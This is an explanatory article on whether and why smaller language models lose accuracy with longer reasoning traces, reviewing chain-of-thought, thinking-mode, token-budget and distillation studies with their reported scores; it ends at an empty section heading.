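# Why weaker language models can get worse with longer reasoning

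## What a reasoning trace is and what "worse with longer reasoning" can mean

A language model generates text by predicting it piece by piece. Models often answer hard questions better when they write out intermediate steps first. Weaker models score lower than others on the same tasks, usually because they have fewer parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They do not always benefit from writing out steps, and in some experiments they answer less accurately the longer they write. "Worse with longer reasoning" can refer to several different measurements, and people often quote a result from one as if it came from another.

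### Why written steps help

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, it passes the whole text so far through a fixed stack of layers and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model cannot delete earlier tokens, so every token, right or wrong, becomes input for all the tokens after it.

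The model has the same number of layers for a hard token as for an easy one. Suppose a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that answers at once has to do both operations before its first output token. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used this example to introduce the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The model's direct answer was 27. With written steps, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9, and the second calculation could use the 3 it had already written. The same seems to hold for much newer models. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the improvements come from longer contexts and not from deeper computation per token.

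A reasoning trace is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. "Chain of thought" is the technique of getting a model to write one, originally by putting a few worked examples before the question.

Wei and colleagues tested whether written steps help only because each extra token brings another round of computation. They used LaMDA, a Google model of 137 billion parameters (137B), and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The model solved 6.5% of the problems when it answered directly and 14.3% when it wrote out steps first. It solved 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, and 6.1% when it wrote the steps after the answer. The benefit therefore came from what the steps contained, so bad steps might do damage.

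### From large models to small ones

For small models in 2022, the steps mostly were bad. These are some of the scores that Wei and colleagues reported on GSM8K, in percent of problems solved:

| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | Steps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420M | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| LaMDA | 2B | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| LaMDA | 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68B | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 |
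| PaLM | 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The paper puts the threshold for gains from chain of thought at roughly 100 billion parameters, although PaLM tripled its score at 62 billion. Below 10 billion, chain of thought hurt most models. Their steps were "fluent but illogical", their arithmetic was poor, and they often repeated themselves or never gave an answer that the researchers could extract. Missing answers probably explain why the smallest LaMDA fell from 23.5% to 8.3% on AQuA, a five-option multiple-choice test where blind guessing would score 20%.

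None of these models had been specially trained to reason, so the result concerns what a small model can do with prompting alone. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) later reported that small models acquired some of the ability, within limited domains, after supervised fine-tuning on step-by-step answers from large ones. Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which a model learns to imitate example answers. When a larger model wrote the examples, this is a form of distillation.

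The other main method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes those that earn a reward more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a model this way, rewarding only a correct final answer and a fixed format, not the steps themselves. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces also grew steadily longer and filled with reflection, meaning passages, often opened by "wait", in which the model rechecks its work, expresses doubt about it or starts again. DeepSeek then distilled its finished model, R1, into smaller ones. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the versions built on Qwen2.5, which have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, were trained on about 800,000 samples.

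Reasoning models are trained to write a long trace before answering. Many now have a thinking mode that users can turn off to make the same model answer directly. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models with this option, the smallest of which has 0.6 billion parameters. Users can also set a token budget, the maximum number of tokens the model may write before it is cut off. When a Qwen3 trace reaches the limit, the software stops it and inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the model must answer now.

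Thinking modes are no longer limited to large models. Thirteen of the 21 open models in *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of decisions about images, video and other inputs, have one. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) lists Google's compact Gemma 4 E2B among its reasoning models. That benchmark also counts models with 12 billion parameters as small, though many researchers would use the word only for models with about 3 billion or fewer.

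### Four comparisons

Researchers can test whether longer reasoning helps or hurts a model by switching its thinking mode on and off, changing its token budget, sorting its answers by length, or training it on long traces and testing it before and after. Longer reasoning can appear to help a model in one of these comparisons and hurt the same model in another.

The simplest comparison is between thinking switched on and thinking switched off. According to the Qwen3 report, Qwen3-0.6B scores 77.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, with thinking on and 55.2% with it off. A user can choose a setting from this result, but two points aren't enough to show whether half the trace would have done as well or better. The Qwen team also used different sampling settings in the two modes, so length isn't the only difference. Still, the comparison gives little support to the idea that thinking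 is wasted on small models. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) found that on simple reasoning tasks, the gain from switching thinking on was largest below 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Changing the token budget comes closer to testing the effect of length. *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams of models must coordinate their actions on a bomb, tested Qwen-3.8-Flash with three budgets. The teams succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens, and 59.7% with no cap. *S1Arena-MM* uses a stricter design. It cuts a single trace at points between 0 and 2,048 tokens and reads off the answer after each cut, so the longer versions start with the same text as the shorter ones.

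Even then, a low score at a small budget may result from the interruption rather than the shorter reasoning. The models in *S1Arena-MM* do not see their budget and can be cut off in the middle of a calculation. A budget of zero can also give different results from switching thinking off. Several models, including Qwen3.8-27B, were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video with an emptied trace than with thinking off. Some models do need a cap. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 4-billion-parameter Qwen models that reasoned indefinitely on some prompts, and it calls the 32,000-token limit used in its evaluation arbitrary.

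Because sampling is random, a model that answers the same question many times will write traces of different lengths, and researchers can check whether the longer ones are wrong more often. In a case study on one coding problem, *SEER* (2025) found that the failed attempts of a 7-billion-parameter distilled model had a median length of 9,489 tokens, against 8,296 for the successful ones. This shows that length and failure go together, but not which causes the other. A trace may go wrong because it is long, or it may grow long because an early step went wrong and the model kept searching.

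The ambiguity gets worse when researchers pool traces from different questions. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that accuracy falls steadily with length across 960 traces that a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model wrote for 30 AIME problems. Models tend to write longer traces and make more errors on hard problems, so difficulty may explain part of that decline.

Comparing a model before and after training on long traces shows developers whether the training helped. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that its distilled models beat their original instruction-tuned counterparts, but in other experiments small models became less accurate after training, an effect known as Long CoT Degradation. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because training alters the model's parameters and can also change its knowledge, style and answer format.

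Problem length is also different from trace length, since a model may handle a long task in a short trace or write a long trace for an easy one. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* extended the chain of steps within its problems to 128 and found that this alone produced no early point of failure in small or large models. This finding is evidence about longer tasks rather than longer traces.

### Waste and harm

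Researchers use "overthinking" for any reasoning beyond what a question needs. Some of this extra reasoning only wastes tokens. Across five reasoning models, *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had reached its final answer. Other extra reasoning replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) separated verbose reasoning from harmful reasoning by splitting each trace at its line breaks and forcing the model to answer after every piece. Once a forced answer was correct, the rest of the trace counted as verbose if the final answer was also correct and harmful if it was wrong. On AIME 2025, a Qwen3 model scored 25.0% with no trace and 58.3% with its full trace. It would have scored 91.7% if each trace had been stopped at the first correct forced answer, which requires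 the answer key.

The 91.7% figure is generous because the average trace had 372 pieces, which gives the model hundreds of tries, and a single lucky hit counts as reaching the answer. Luck cannot easily explain all of it, since AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999, and in separate tests with images the team found more harmful overthinking on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones. But in the same results, the full trace beat no trace by 33 points, so a trace can contain a lot of harmful reasoning and still help a lot overall.

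Cutting wasted reasoning does not necessarily improve accuracy. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped their image-reading models as soon as the answer had stayed the same for two steps, the average trace shrank from 17.2 pieces to 5.1, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) separately measures waste, as the share of tokens written after the best stopping point, and harm, as the accuracy lost by going on.

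### Three claims about weaker models

If we plot a model's accuracy against trace length, the curve usually rises, peaks and then declines, according to Hu and colleagues. The trace length at the peak is the optimal length for that model on that task. The claim that weaker models do badly with long reasoning could mean that their curves are lower everywhere, peak at a different length, or drop more steeply after the peak.

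A weaker model's curve is lower almost by definition, and this doesn't show how length affects its accuracy. A weak model that scores 30% on short traces and 40% on long ones is still weak, but it does better with longer reasoning.

If weak and strong models peak at different reasoning lengths, a budget that suits a strong model could be wrong for a weak one. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives an optimal length that shrinks as models become larger and more capable. This would imply that weaker models peak later, contrary to the intuition that they should reason briefly.

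Only a steeper drop in accuracy for weaker models would mean that too much reasoning hurts them more than strong ones, and this is the hardest of the three to establish. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to MATH-500 into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, fell from 93.3% at its peak to 44.4% in the longest group, while its 7-billion-parameter distilled version fell from 91.1% to 24.4%. The smaller model's drop was steeper, but the groups mix easy questions with hard ones, and the paper treats an unusually long trace from these two models as a sign that they are struggling, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the drop. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a far smaller model than R1, still scored 84.4% in its longest group, only a few points below its peak, so training seems to matter at least as much as size.

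How serious a loss looks can also depend on whether it is measured in points or as a share of the model's correct answers. In the 2022 results, the smallest LaMDA lost 2.2 points on GSM8K when it wrote out its steps, far less than R1's fall of 49 points. But it scored only 2.6 without the steps, so it lost more than four fifths of its correct answers.

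## What happens to accuracy when models of different sizes are made to reason more

Researchers can keep hard questions from distorting the comparison by setting the amount of reasoning themselves and giving the model the same questions each time. If extra reasoning hurts weaker models more, smaller models should lose more accuracy in these experiments. This happens in some model families, but in others the larger model loses accuracy while the smaller one gains.

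### Step-by-step prompts for code

Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, tested whether a request for reasoning helps small models write programs. They put a one-line comment before each problem, telling the model to think step by step before implementing, and compared the results with those for the bare problem. Their two main models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters and DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion. Each comes in a base version, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which has had further training in following requests. These are the shares of the 164 Python problems in HumanEval that the models solved, in percent:

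| Model | Version | Bare problem | Step-by-step comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | base | 9.8 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | base | 17.7 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | base | 15.9 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | instruction-tuned | 64.6 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | instruction-tuned | 84.1 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | instruction-tuned | 84.1 | 86.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | base | 9.1 | 6.7 |
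| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | instruction-tuned | 67.7 | 65.9 |

The instruction-tuned Qwen models fit the idea that weaker models lose more. The smallest lost 15.2 points, while the changes at 7 and 14 billion parameters were too small to distinguish from chance. DeepSeek-Coder is slightly smaller than the smallest Qwen model and hardly changed, but it is weak evidence against this idea because the comment barely lengthened its reasoning. It wrote only 2 more tokens on average, compared with 112 more for the small Qwen model.

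Ghoshal and colleagues estimate that a 512-token limit explains about a third of Qwen's loss. With the comment, 9.1% of its answers hit the limit before the code was complete, up from 1.2%, and all of those failed. The rest of the loss came from worse code. Among answers that fitted within the limit, the share of correct ones fell from 66.7% to 52.3%. The team suspects that the small model's explanations compete with its code, and that Qwen's instruction tuning contained more explanatory prose than DeepSeek's, but it could not inspect either company's training data.

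The step-by-step comment raised the 1.5B base model's score by 13.4 points, but it also shortened the model's output from 317 tokens to 253, so the gain is weaker evidence for reasoning than it appears. On a held-out half of the problems, a comment asking for type hints, which label the kind of data a program handles, raised the score from 4.9% to 22.0%, while the step-by-step comment raised it only to 15.9%. Wording also mattered for the instruction-tuned version. On the same half, it solved 47.6% of the problems with no comment, 34.1% with the step-by-step comment and 48.8% with a comment telling it to plan its solution before coding. Since only one of these two requests for reasoning lowered its score, the model probably doesn't have a general problem with reasoning.

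Larger models sometimes lose accuracy too. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Select-then-Solve*, found that chain of thought lowered HumanEval scores by 15 points across four frontier models, about as much as the 1.5B Qwen model lost. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano also did consistently worse on code with step-by-step prompting. The GPT-5 models already reason before they answer, so the prompt may only have added a redundant explanation.

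In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) also tested intermediate amounts of reasoning, giving the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct six budgets from 0 to 512 tokens on 200 tasks that required calling the right software function. A budget of 32 tokens, about a sentence or two, raised accuracy by 45% over no reasoning, but the benefit did not keep growing with length.

### Basic arithmetic before and after reasoning training

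*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 simple tasks, such as sorting numbers, adding them up and finding their median. A program generated new questions, so no model could have memorised them. The best-known result is that Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, scored 78.9%, while Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to write long reasoning traces, scored 72.2% and used 16 times as many tokens.

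The same results contain a smaller pair of Phi models, and they also allow a rougher comparison between Qwen2.5, which answers briefly, and the newer Qwen3, which writes long traces:

| Short-answer model → long-trace model | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini → Phi-4-mini-reasoning (3.8B) | 54.6 → 70.2 | 292 → 3,172 |
| Phi-4 → Phi-4-reasoning (14B) | 78.9 → 72.2 | 379 → 6,066 |
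| Qwen2.5 0.5B → Qwen3 0.6B | 21.3 → 50.0 | 432 → 3,163 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B → Qwen3 1.7B | 43.0 → 70.2 | 265 → 3,157 |
| Qwen2.5 14B → Qwen3 14B | 63.7 → 86.5 | 260 → 3,608 |
| Qwen2.5 32B → Qwen3 32B | 72.9 → 84.1 | 261 → 2,846 |

In the Phi family the smaller model gained almost 16 points and the larger one lost almost 7, the opposite of what one would expect if weakness caused the harm. The Qwen models improved at every size, and the smallest gained the most points, but it also had the most room to improve. Qwen3 made about 63% fewer errors than Qwen2.5 at 14 billion parameters, the largest reduction at any size, and 36% fewer at the smallest size. Qwen3 differs from Qwen2.5 in much more than the length of its traces, so we can't tell from these pairs how much of the improvement came from longer reasoning.

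Phi-4-reasoning lost accuracy when it was made to write less. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, it fell from 72.2% to 53.5%, and a sister model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, fell from 69.5% to 44.3%. Phi-4-reasoning's capped answers averaged 1,013 tokens, so the cap must have cut off nearly all of them. But when Srivastava and colleagues instead asked the model to be concise, it used 63% fewer tokens and still lost accuracy. Its lower accuracy compared with Phi-4 therefore looks more like a side effect of the training than a direct result of long traces. Much of what it wrote was still unnecessary. For one division, it wrote 1,456 tokens and checked the result three times, while Phi-4 used 47 tokens.

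### Forcing a model to continue

A model normally ends its trace by producing a special token. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), a different group from Ghoshal's, blocked that token and inserted the word "Wait" to make the model continue. They did this several times per question and measured accuracy after each extension. The three models they tested were all distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and had 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters.

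On GSM8K, the 1.5B model scored 82.2% with its normal traces, which averaged 385 tokens. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens and then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. On MATH-500, where its normal traces were already 2,657 tokens long, it gained 1.5 points by 4,983 tokens but ended at 78.3%, about 5 points below its starting accuracy. The larger models' accuracy also rose and then fell on every test. The experiment shows that forcing longer reasoning eventually lowers accuracy in distilled models of up to 8 billion parameters. It included no strong model, so it can't show whether strong models lose less accuracy.

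In one published example, a man buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. The model correctly calculated a profit of $70,000 in its normal trace and again after about 5,000 tokens, but after 12,000 tokens it answered that he had lost $10,000.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by the spread of the model's answers. Suppose the model samples its answer, a single number, from a bell curve with spread *s*, whose centre lies at a distance *d* from the right answer. The reward for an answer follows another bell curve, with its peak at the right answer and a width of *w*. The average reward is then

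1/√(2π(*s*² + *w*²)) × exp(−*d*² / (2(*s*² + *w*²)))

If a model's answers are centred far from the right answer and their spread is small, nearly every sample misses. A wider spread puts some samples near the right answer, so the average reward rises even though the centre is no closer to it. If the spread keeps growing, most samples land far away again and the reward falls. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that early gains from extra reasoning are largely an illusion.

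They then checked whether longer traces spread the answers out. After each "Wait", they sampled several final answers from the 1.5B model and computed their entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and increases as they vary more. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 at 385 tokens to 2.79 at 6,136. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy was still improving, and to 3.0 by the end.

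The measurements fit the explanation but don't prove it. The formula assumes that the centre of the curve stays fixed, which excludes the possibility that a model might use the extra tokens to find a mistake and get closer to the right answer. A model that abandons correct answers in some samples would also produce more scattered answers, and the scatter would then be a result of the errors. Users still benefit from the early gain, since they get the right answer on 87 questions out of 100 instead of 82.

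In this formula, the average reward peaks where *s*² + *w*² equals *d*². A model whose aim is further off therefore benefits from more added spread before it starts to lose, while a model that already aims well loses from any added spread. If weaker models aim worse and extra tokens scatter all models' answers equally fast, weak models should tolerate more extra reasoning than strong ones. But the scattering may well not be equally fast, since a weak model's answers could scatter sooner.

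Forcing "Wait" is an artificial way to lengthen reasoning, because it makes the model continue after it would have stopped. When the team split a budget of 16,000 tokens among separate traces of normal length and took the most common answer, the 1.5B model scored about 10 points higher on GSM8K than with a single normal trace, so the total amount of text was not the problem.

### Thinking mode in current small models

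Alibaba publishes scores for its smallest Qwen3.5 models, released in March 2026, with thinking mode on and off. The model cards on Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 0.8B* and *Qwen3.5 2B* pages include these results, in percent:

| Test | 0.8B, off | 0.8B, on | 2B, off | 2B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 29.7 | 42.3 | 55.3 | 66.5 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 16.9 | 21.3 | 30.4 | 37.5 |
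| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 52.1 | 44.0 | 61.2 | 78.6 |
| CountBench (counting objects in images) | 68.6 | 77.0 | 86.8 | 91.4 |
| OmniDocBench (reading documents) | 70.6 | 61.0 | 80.9 | 79.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical questions with images) | 25.3 | 17.1 | 19.1 | 26.9 |

Both models scored 4 to 13 points higher with thinking mode than without it on all five text-based knowledge tests that Alibaba ran in both modes. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that very small models should answer without reasoning first.

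On IFEval, which checks instructions such as a required length or format, thinking lowered the 0.8B model's score by 8 points and raised the 2B model's by 17. The older Qwen3-1.7B gained 4 points on the same test. The 0.8B model also lost far more than the 2B model on documents, and on medical images it lost about as much as the 2B model gained. These results connect weakness with harm from thinking, since the models belong to one family and were given the same tests. But the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Both models lost about 5 points on PMC-VQA, another set of medical image questions.

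With thinking on, the 0.8B model scored 11.9% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. Blind guessing would score about 25%, so many of its traces probably ended without a usable answer. Alibaba warns that both models are prone to getting stuck in loops in this mode. The company Artificial Analysis found a similar result on the Diamond version of the test, where the 0.8B model scored 11.1% with thinking and 23.6% without, according to Design for Online's *Qwen3.5 0.8B (Reasoning)* (2026) and *Qwen3.5 0.8B (Non-reasoning)* (2026) pages, which repost the company's scores. The 2B model scored 45.6% with thinking and 43.8% without, according to the site's *Qwen3.5 2B (Reasoning)* and *Qwen3.5 2B (Non-reasoning)* pages.

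In the reposted scores for τ²-Bench, in which a model has to help a simulated customer, the 0.8B model scored 17.5 points lower with thinking on, and the 2B model 12.6 points lower. But the 0.8B model's reposted score with thinking is 47.7%, while Alibaba reports 11.6% on a modified version of the test, so the setup clearly affects scores a great deal.

### Shorter answers from large models

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that long answers can hurt large models more than small ones. Hakim gave 1,485 problems from five standard tests to 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, without asking for step-by-step reasoning. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters were on average 28.4 points more accurate than models with at least 70 billion. The large models did better on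 48.1% of all the problems.

Hakim suspected that the large models were explaining too much. He reran the 115 problems on three small models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and four larger ones, with 32 to 405 billion. One set of prompts limited answers to 50 words for maths problems and 10 for reading tasks. With these limits, the larger models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to about 81%. When the prompts allowed only a final answer, both groups became less accurate, so some explanation was useful.

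The larger models overtook the small ones under the word limit on the selected problems from GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, a set of science and maths questions, but there were only 13 and 11 of these problems, respectively. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the gap between the groups grew slightly, perhaps because the models needed more words to combine facts from several sentences.

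Hakim's choice of problems probably inflates the improvement. Large models had done badly on these problems, and the software always picked the most probable next token, so the original prompt would reproduce most of the same failures. Almost any new wording would give a model another chance. This can't explain the whole improvement, because the same selection favoured the small models, and they lost only about 3 points under the word limit. Hakim also calls the result an upper bound, because he picked the large models partly for their tendency to overthink.

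The word limits were tested only on those 115 problems and might lower accuracy on the others, including the 715 on which the large models did better. The answers to the 115 problems were also short by the standards of reasoning models, averaging 202 tokens for large models and 127 for small ones. The experiment shows that a large model can get an easy problem wrong by writing a paragraph too much, but it has little bearing on traces of several thousand tokens.

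### Higher effort settings in stronger models

Many commercial reasoning models let users choose how much they reason before answering. On the basic arithmetic tasks, Srivastava and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 scored 97% at low, medium and high effort, and GPT-5 scored 97% at medium and high. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 92% without reasoning to 93%, then fell back to 92% at its largest reasoning budget. These changes are too small to mean much, since each commercial model was tested on only 100 questions per task.

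The accuracy of these models neither improved nor collapsed at higher effort settings. At 97%, they had almost no room to improve. The higher settings also lengthened o3's output by only about 8%, while the repeated "Wait" made the 1.5B distilled model write about 40 times as much as usual. The two experiments therefore do not show that strong models stay accurate with the same amount of extra reasoning that makes weak ones fail.

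Harder tasks, like those in *Sanzaru*, better show what strong models gain. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), thinking raised accuracy on short factual questions by 21 points for GPT-5 and by 7 for the smaller GPT-5-mini. So a weaker model can benefit less from reasoning without getting worse.

### How far weakness predicts harm

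The best evidence that longer reasoning hurts weaker models more comes from two Alibaba model families, Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3.5. In both, the smallest model lost accuracy, while the larger ones mostly lost little or gained. These losses occurred only on certain tasks and, for Qwen2.5-Coder, only with certain prompts. The evidence against the pattern includes the Phi models, where reasoning training helped the smaller model and hurt the larger one, and the frontier models that lost 15 points on HumanEval. Ghoshal and colleagues also cite a study of clinical text in which 86.3% of the models did worse with chain of thought, too many for the problem to be limited to weak models.

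A model's size is therefore a poor guide to whether longer reasoning will hurt it. Models with fewer than about 2 billion parameters seem to be more easily hurt, but the task and the model's training seem to matter more. For example, thinking raised the 0.8B Qwen3.5 model's score by 13 points on exam questions but lowered it by 8 on following exact instructions.

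## Small models trained on the long reasoning of larger ones

Developers usually teach a small model to write long reasoning traces through distillation, training it on a larger model's traces and keeping only those that end in a correct answer. DeepSeek's distilled models improved this way, but in several other experiments, small models given the same kind of training wrote much longer answers that were less often correct. Some recovered only after training on many more traces.

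The training objective offers one reason why a model's answers might grow longer before they get better. Suppose the question is *x* and the larger model's trace consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. Fine-tuning adjusts the small model's parameters to minimise

−[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

where *p* is the probability that the small model gives to each token, given the question and the larger model's text up to that point. A "wait" counts as much in this sum as a digit in a calculation. Phrases that open a recheck recur in trace after trace, so a model can pick them up quickly. It is harder to learn when to recheck and how to do it correctly, because that depends on the problem.

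### A dip and a partial recovery

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, measured the effect of such training on nine instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They took one correct trace per problem from a public collection of about 225,000 maths problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and built training sets of 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000, 128,000 and 220,000 traces. They fine-tuned each model separately on each set and tested the results on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (an easier competition than AIME) and MATH-500, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer.

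After training on 8,000 traces, models in all three families wrote much longer answers and scored lower. Gemma-3-1B declined most, from an average accuracy of 24% before training to about 6%. Even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%. Luo and colleagues named the effect Long CoT Degradation.

More traces helped every model, but the smaller ones needed more of them and regained less. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its original score after 16,000 traces, and the 1.5B model slightly exceeded its own after 32,000. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B never regained their original scores. With all 220,000 traces, the 0.5B model scored 11%, down from 14% before training, and Gemma scored 15%.

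Answers became shorter as accuracy recovered. After training on 32,000 traces, the 14B model scored 66% with about 4,000 tokens per answer, while the 7B model scored 53% with about 5,000. All the training sets contained the same kind of long trace, so the extra length when accuracy was lowest can't come from longer examples alone and looks more like a result of poor imitation.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes a similar pattern within training runs. Responses grew sharply longer at first, then gradually shortened, and they tended to be longest when performance was weakest. Early in training, the models often kept exploring unproductive paths. As performance recovered, the models checked their work more in their correct responses, so reflection wasn't necessarily the problem.

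### Reflection as a copied style

Luo and colleagues explain the dip in two steps. A small model first copies the surface features of long reasoning, which makes its answers longer. The longer answers then give it more chances to make mistakes.

To test the first step, they counted reflective answers on MATH-500, using both a search for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again" and classification by GPT-4o-mini. Fewer than 5% of the Qwen models' answers were reflective before training, compared with about 75% after training on 8,000 traces. In the 1.5B and 3B models, reflective answers were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others, whatever the size of the training set. Reflection may not account for the whole difference, because hard problems may lead to both more checking and longer answers. The increase in reflective answers is stronger evidence of an effect of training, since the test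 problems stayed the same.

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found the change of style by another method. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on long traces, then checked how highly the original model would have ranked each token the fine-tuned model wrote at the same point. The largest shifts were mostly in stylistic words, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". In one example, the fine-tuned model correctly works out that the largest value of *y* on a circle is 49, then questions the result several times, rearranges the same equation again and gets 49 again.

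A small model may store much of this habit separately from the rest of what it learns. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the original ones fixed. They compared the added weights across many training runs and identified a part that the models shared when their teachers wrote long reflective traces. With this part removed, the models used words of reflection only 0.2% to 10% as often as before and mostly wrote short, complete solutions. Removing random parts of similar strength often worked nearly as well, so the habit is less precisely located than this result suggests.

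On average, none of the models edited to remove the habit beat the untrained model on MATH-500. Copied reflection therefore explains the length better than it explains the lost accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also made a series of teachers that gave progressively shorter solutions, by blending the weights of a reasoning model with those of a model that gives short answers. All the teachers solved the same training problems. As the teachers' solutions got shorter, the small models became more accurate, mostly because fewer of their answers hit the length limit. But even when the teacher gave only short answers, the small models scored lower than they had before fine-tuning in six of nine teacher-student pairs. Fine-tuning itself therefore caused some of the damage, whatever the length of the examples.

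### A sum that the model used to get right

For the second step of their explanation, Luo and colleagues wanted a test that needed no mathematical knowledge or choice of strategy. They generated 400 arithmetic expressions, each with 5 to 15 operations on whole numbers from 1 to 100, in which every intermediate result was also a whole number. After training on 8,000 traces, most models did much worse. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy dropped by 30%, while its average answer grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. The two smaller Llama models were exceptions, but they had scored below 20% before training. With more traces, accuracy gradually recovered, as it had on the competition problems.

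One of the published problems is

(14 × 21 × 38 + 32 + 23 + 31 + 3) − 11 + 59 + 71 + 60

Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved it in about ten short lines. It multiplied 14 by 21 to get 294 and 294 by 38 to get 11,172. Adding the other numbers in the brackets gave 11,261, and subtracting 11 gave 11,250. The version trained on 8,000 traces also got this far without a mistake. The two then diverged:

| Step | Before training | After 8,000 traces |
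|---|---|---|
| Add 59 to 11,250 | 11,309 | 11,299 |
| Add 71 | 11,380 | 11,370 |
| Add 60 | 11,440 | 11,430 |

The original model added 59 in one step. The fine-tuned model split it into 50 and 9, wrote that 11,250 + 50 is 11,290 instead of 11,300, and kept this error of 10 through to the end. For the last addition, it tried several ways of adding 60 and got 11,340 before settling on 11,430.

The model then tried a better approach. It added 59, 71 and 60 first and correctly got 190, which left only 11,250 + 190 to work out. But when it added the last 90 to 11,350, it got 11,340, so this total was wrong too. The two methods disagreed, which should have been a sign of an error. The model went back to its first method, repeated that 11,250 + 50 is 11,290, and marked the step as correct. It made this mistake at least four times. It finally attributed the disagreement to the order of operations,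 rejected the second method and answered 11,430, after more than 5,000 tokens.

The version trained on 64,000 traces also wrote a long answer with repeated checks. It combined the last three numbers into 190, added them correctly and confirmed 11,440 in several ways. The long checks did no harm here because their arithmetic was right.

The example fits the idea that extra steps bring extra chances for error, since the original model never had to calculate 11,250 + 50. It also shows that a recheck adds little if the model repeats its earlier mistake. But it is a single example, chosen by the team to illustrate its explanation. Fine-tuning both damaged the models' arithmetic and lengthened their answers, and the arithmetic test as a whole can't rule out that these effects were separate.

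### Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning

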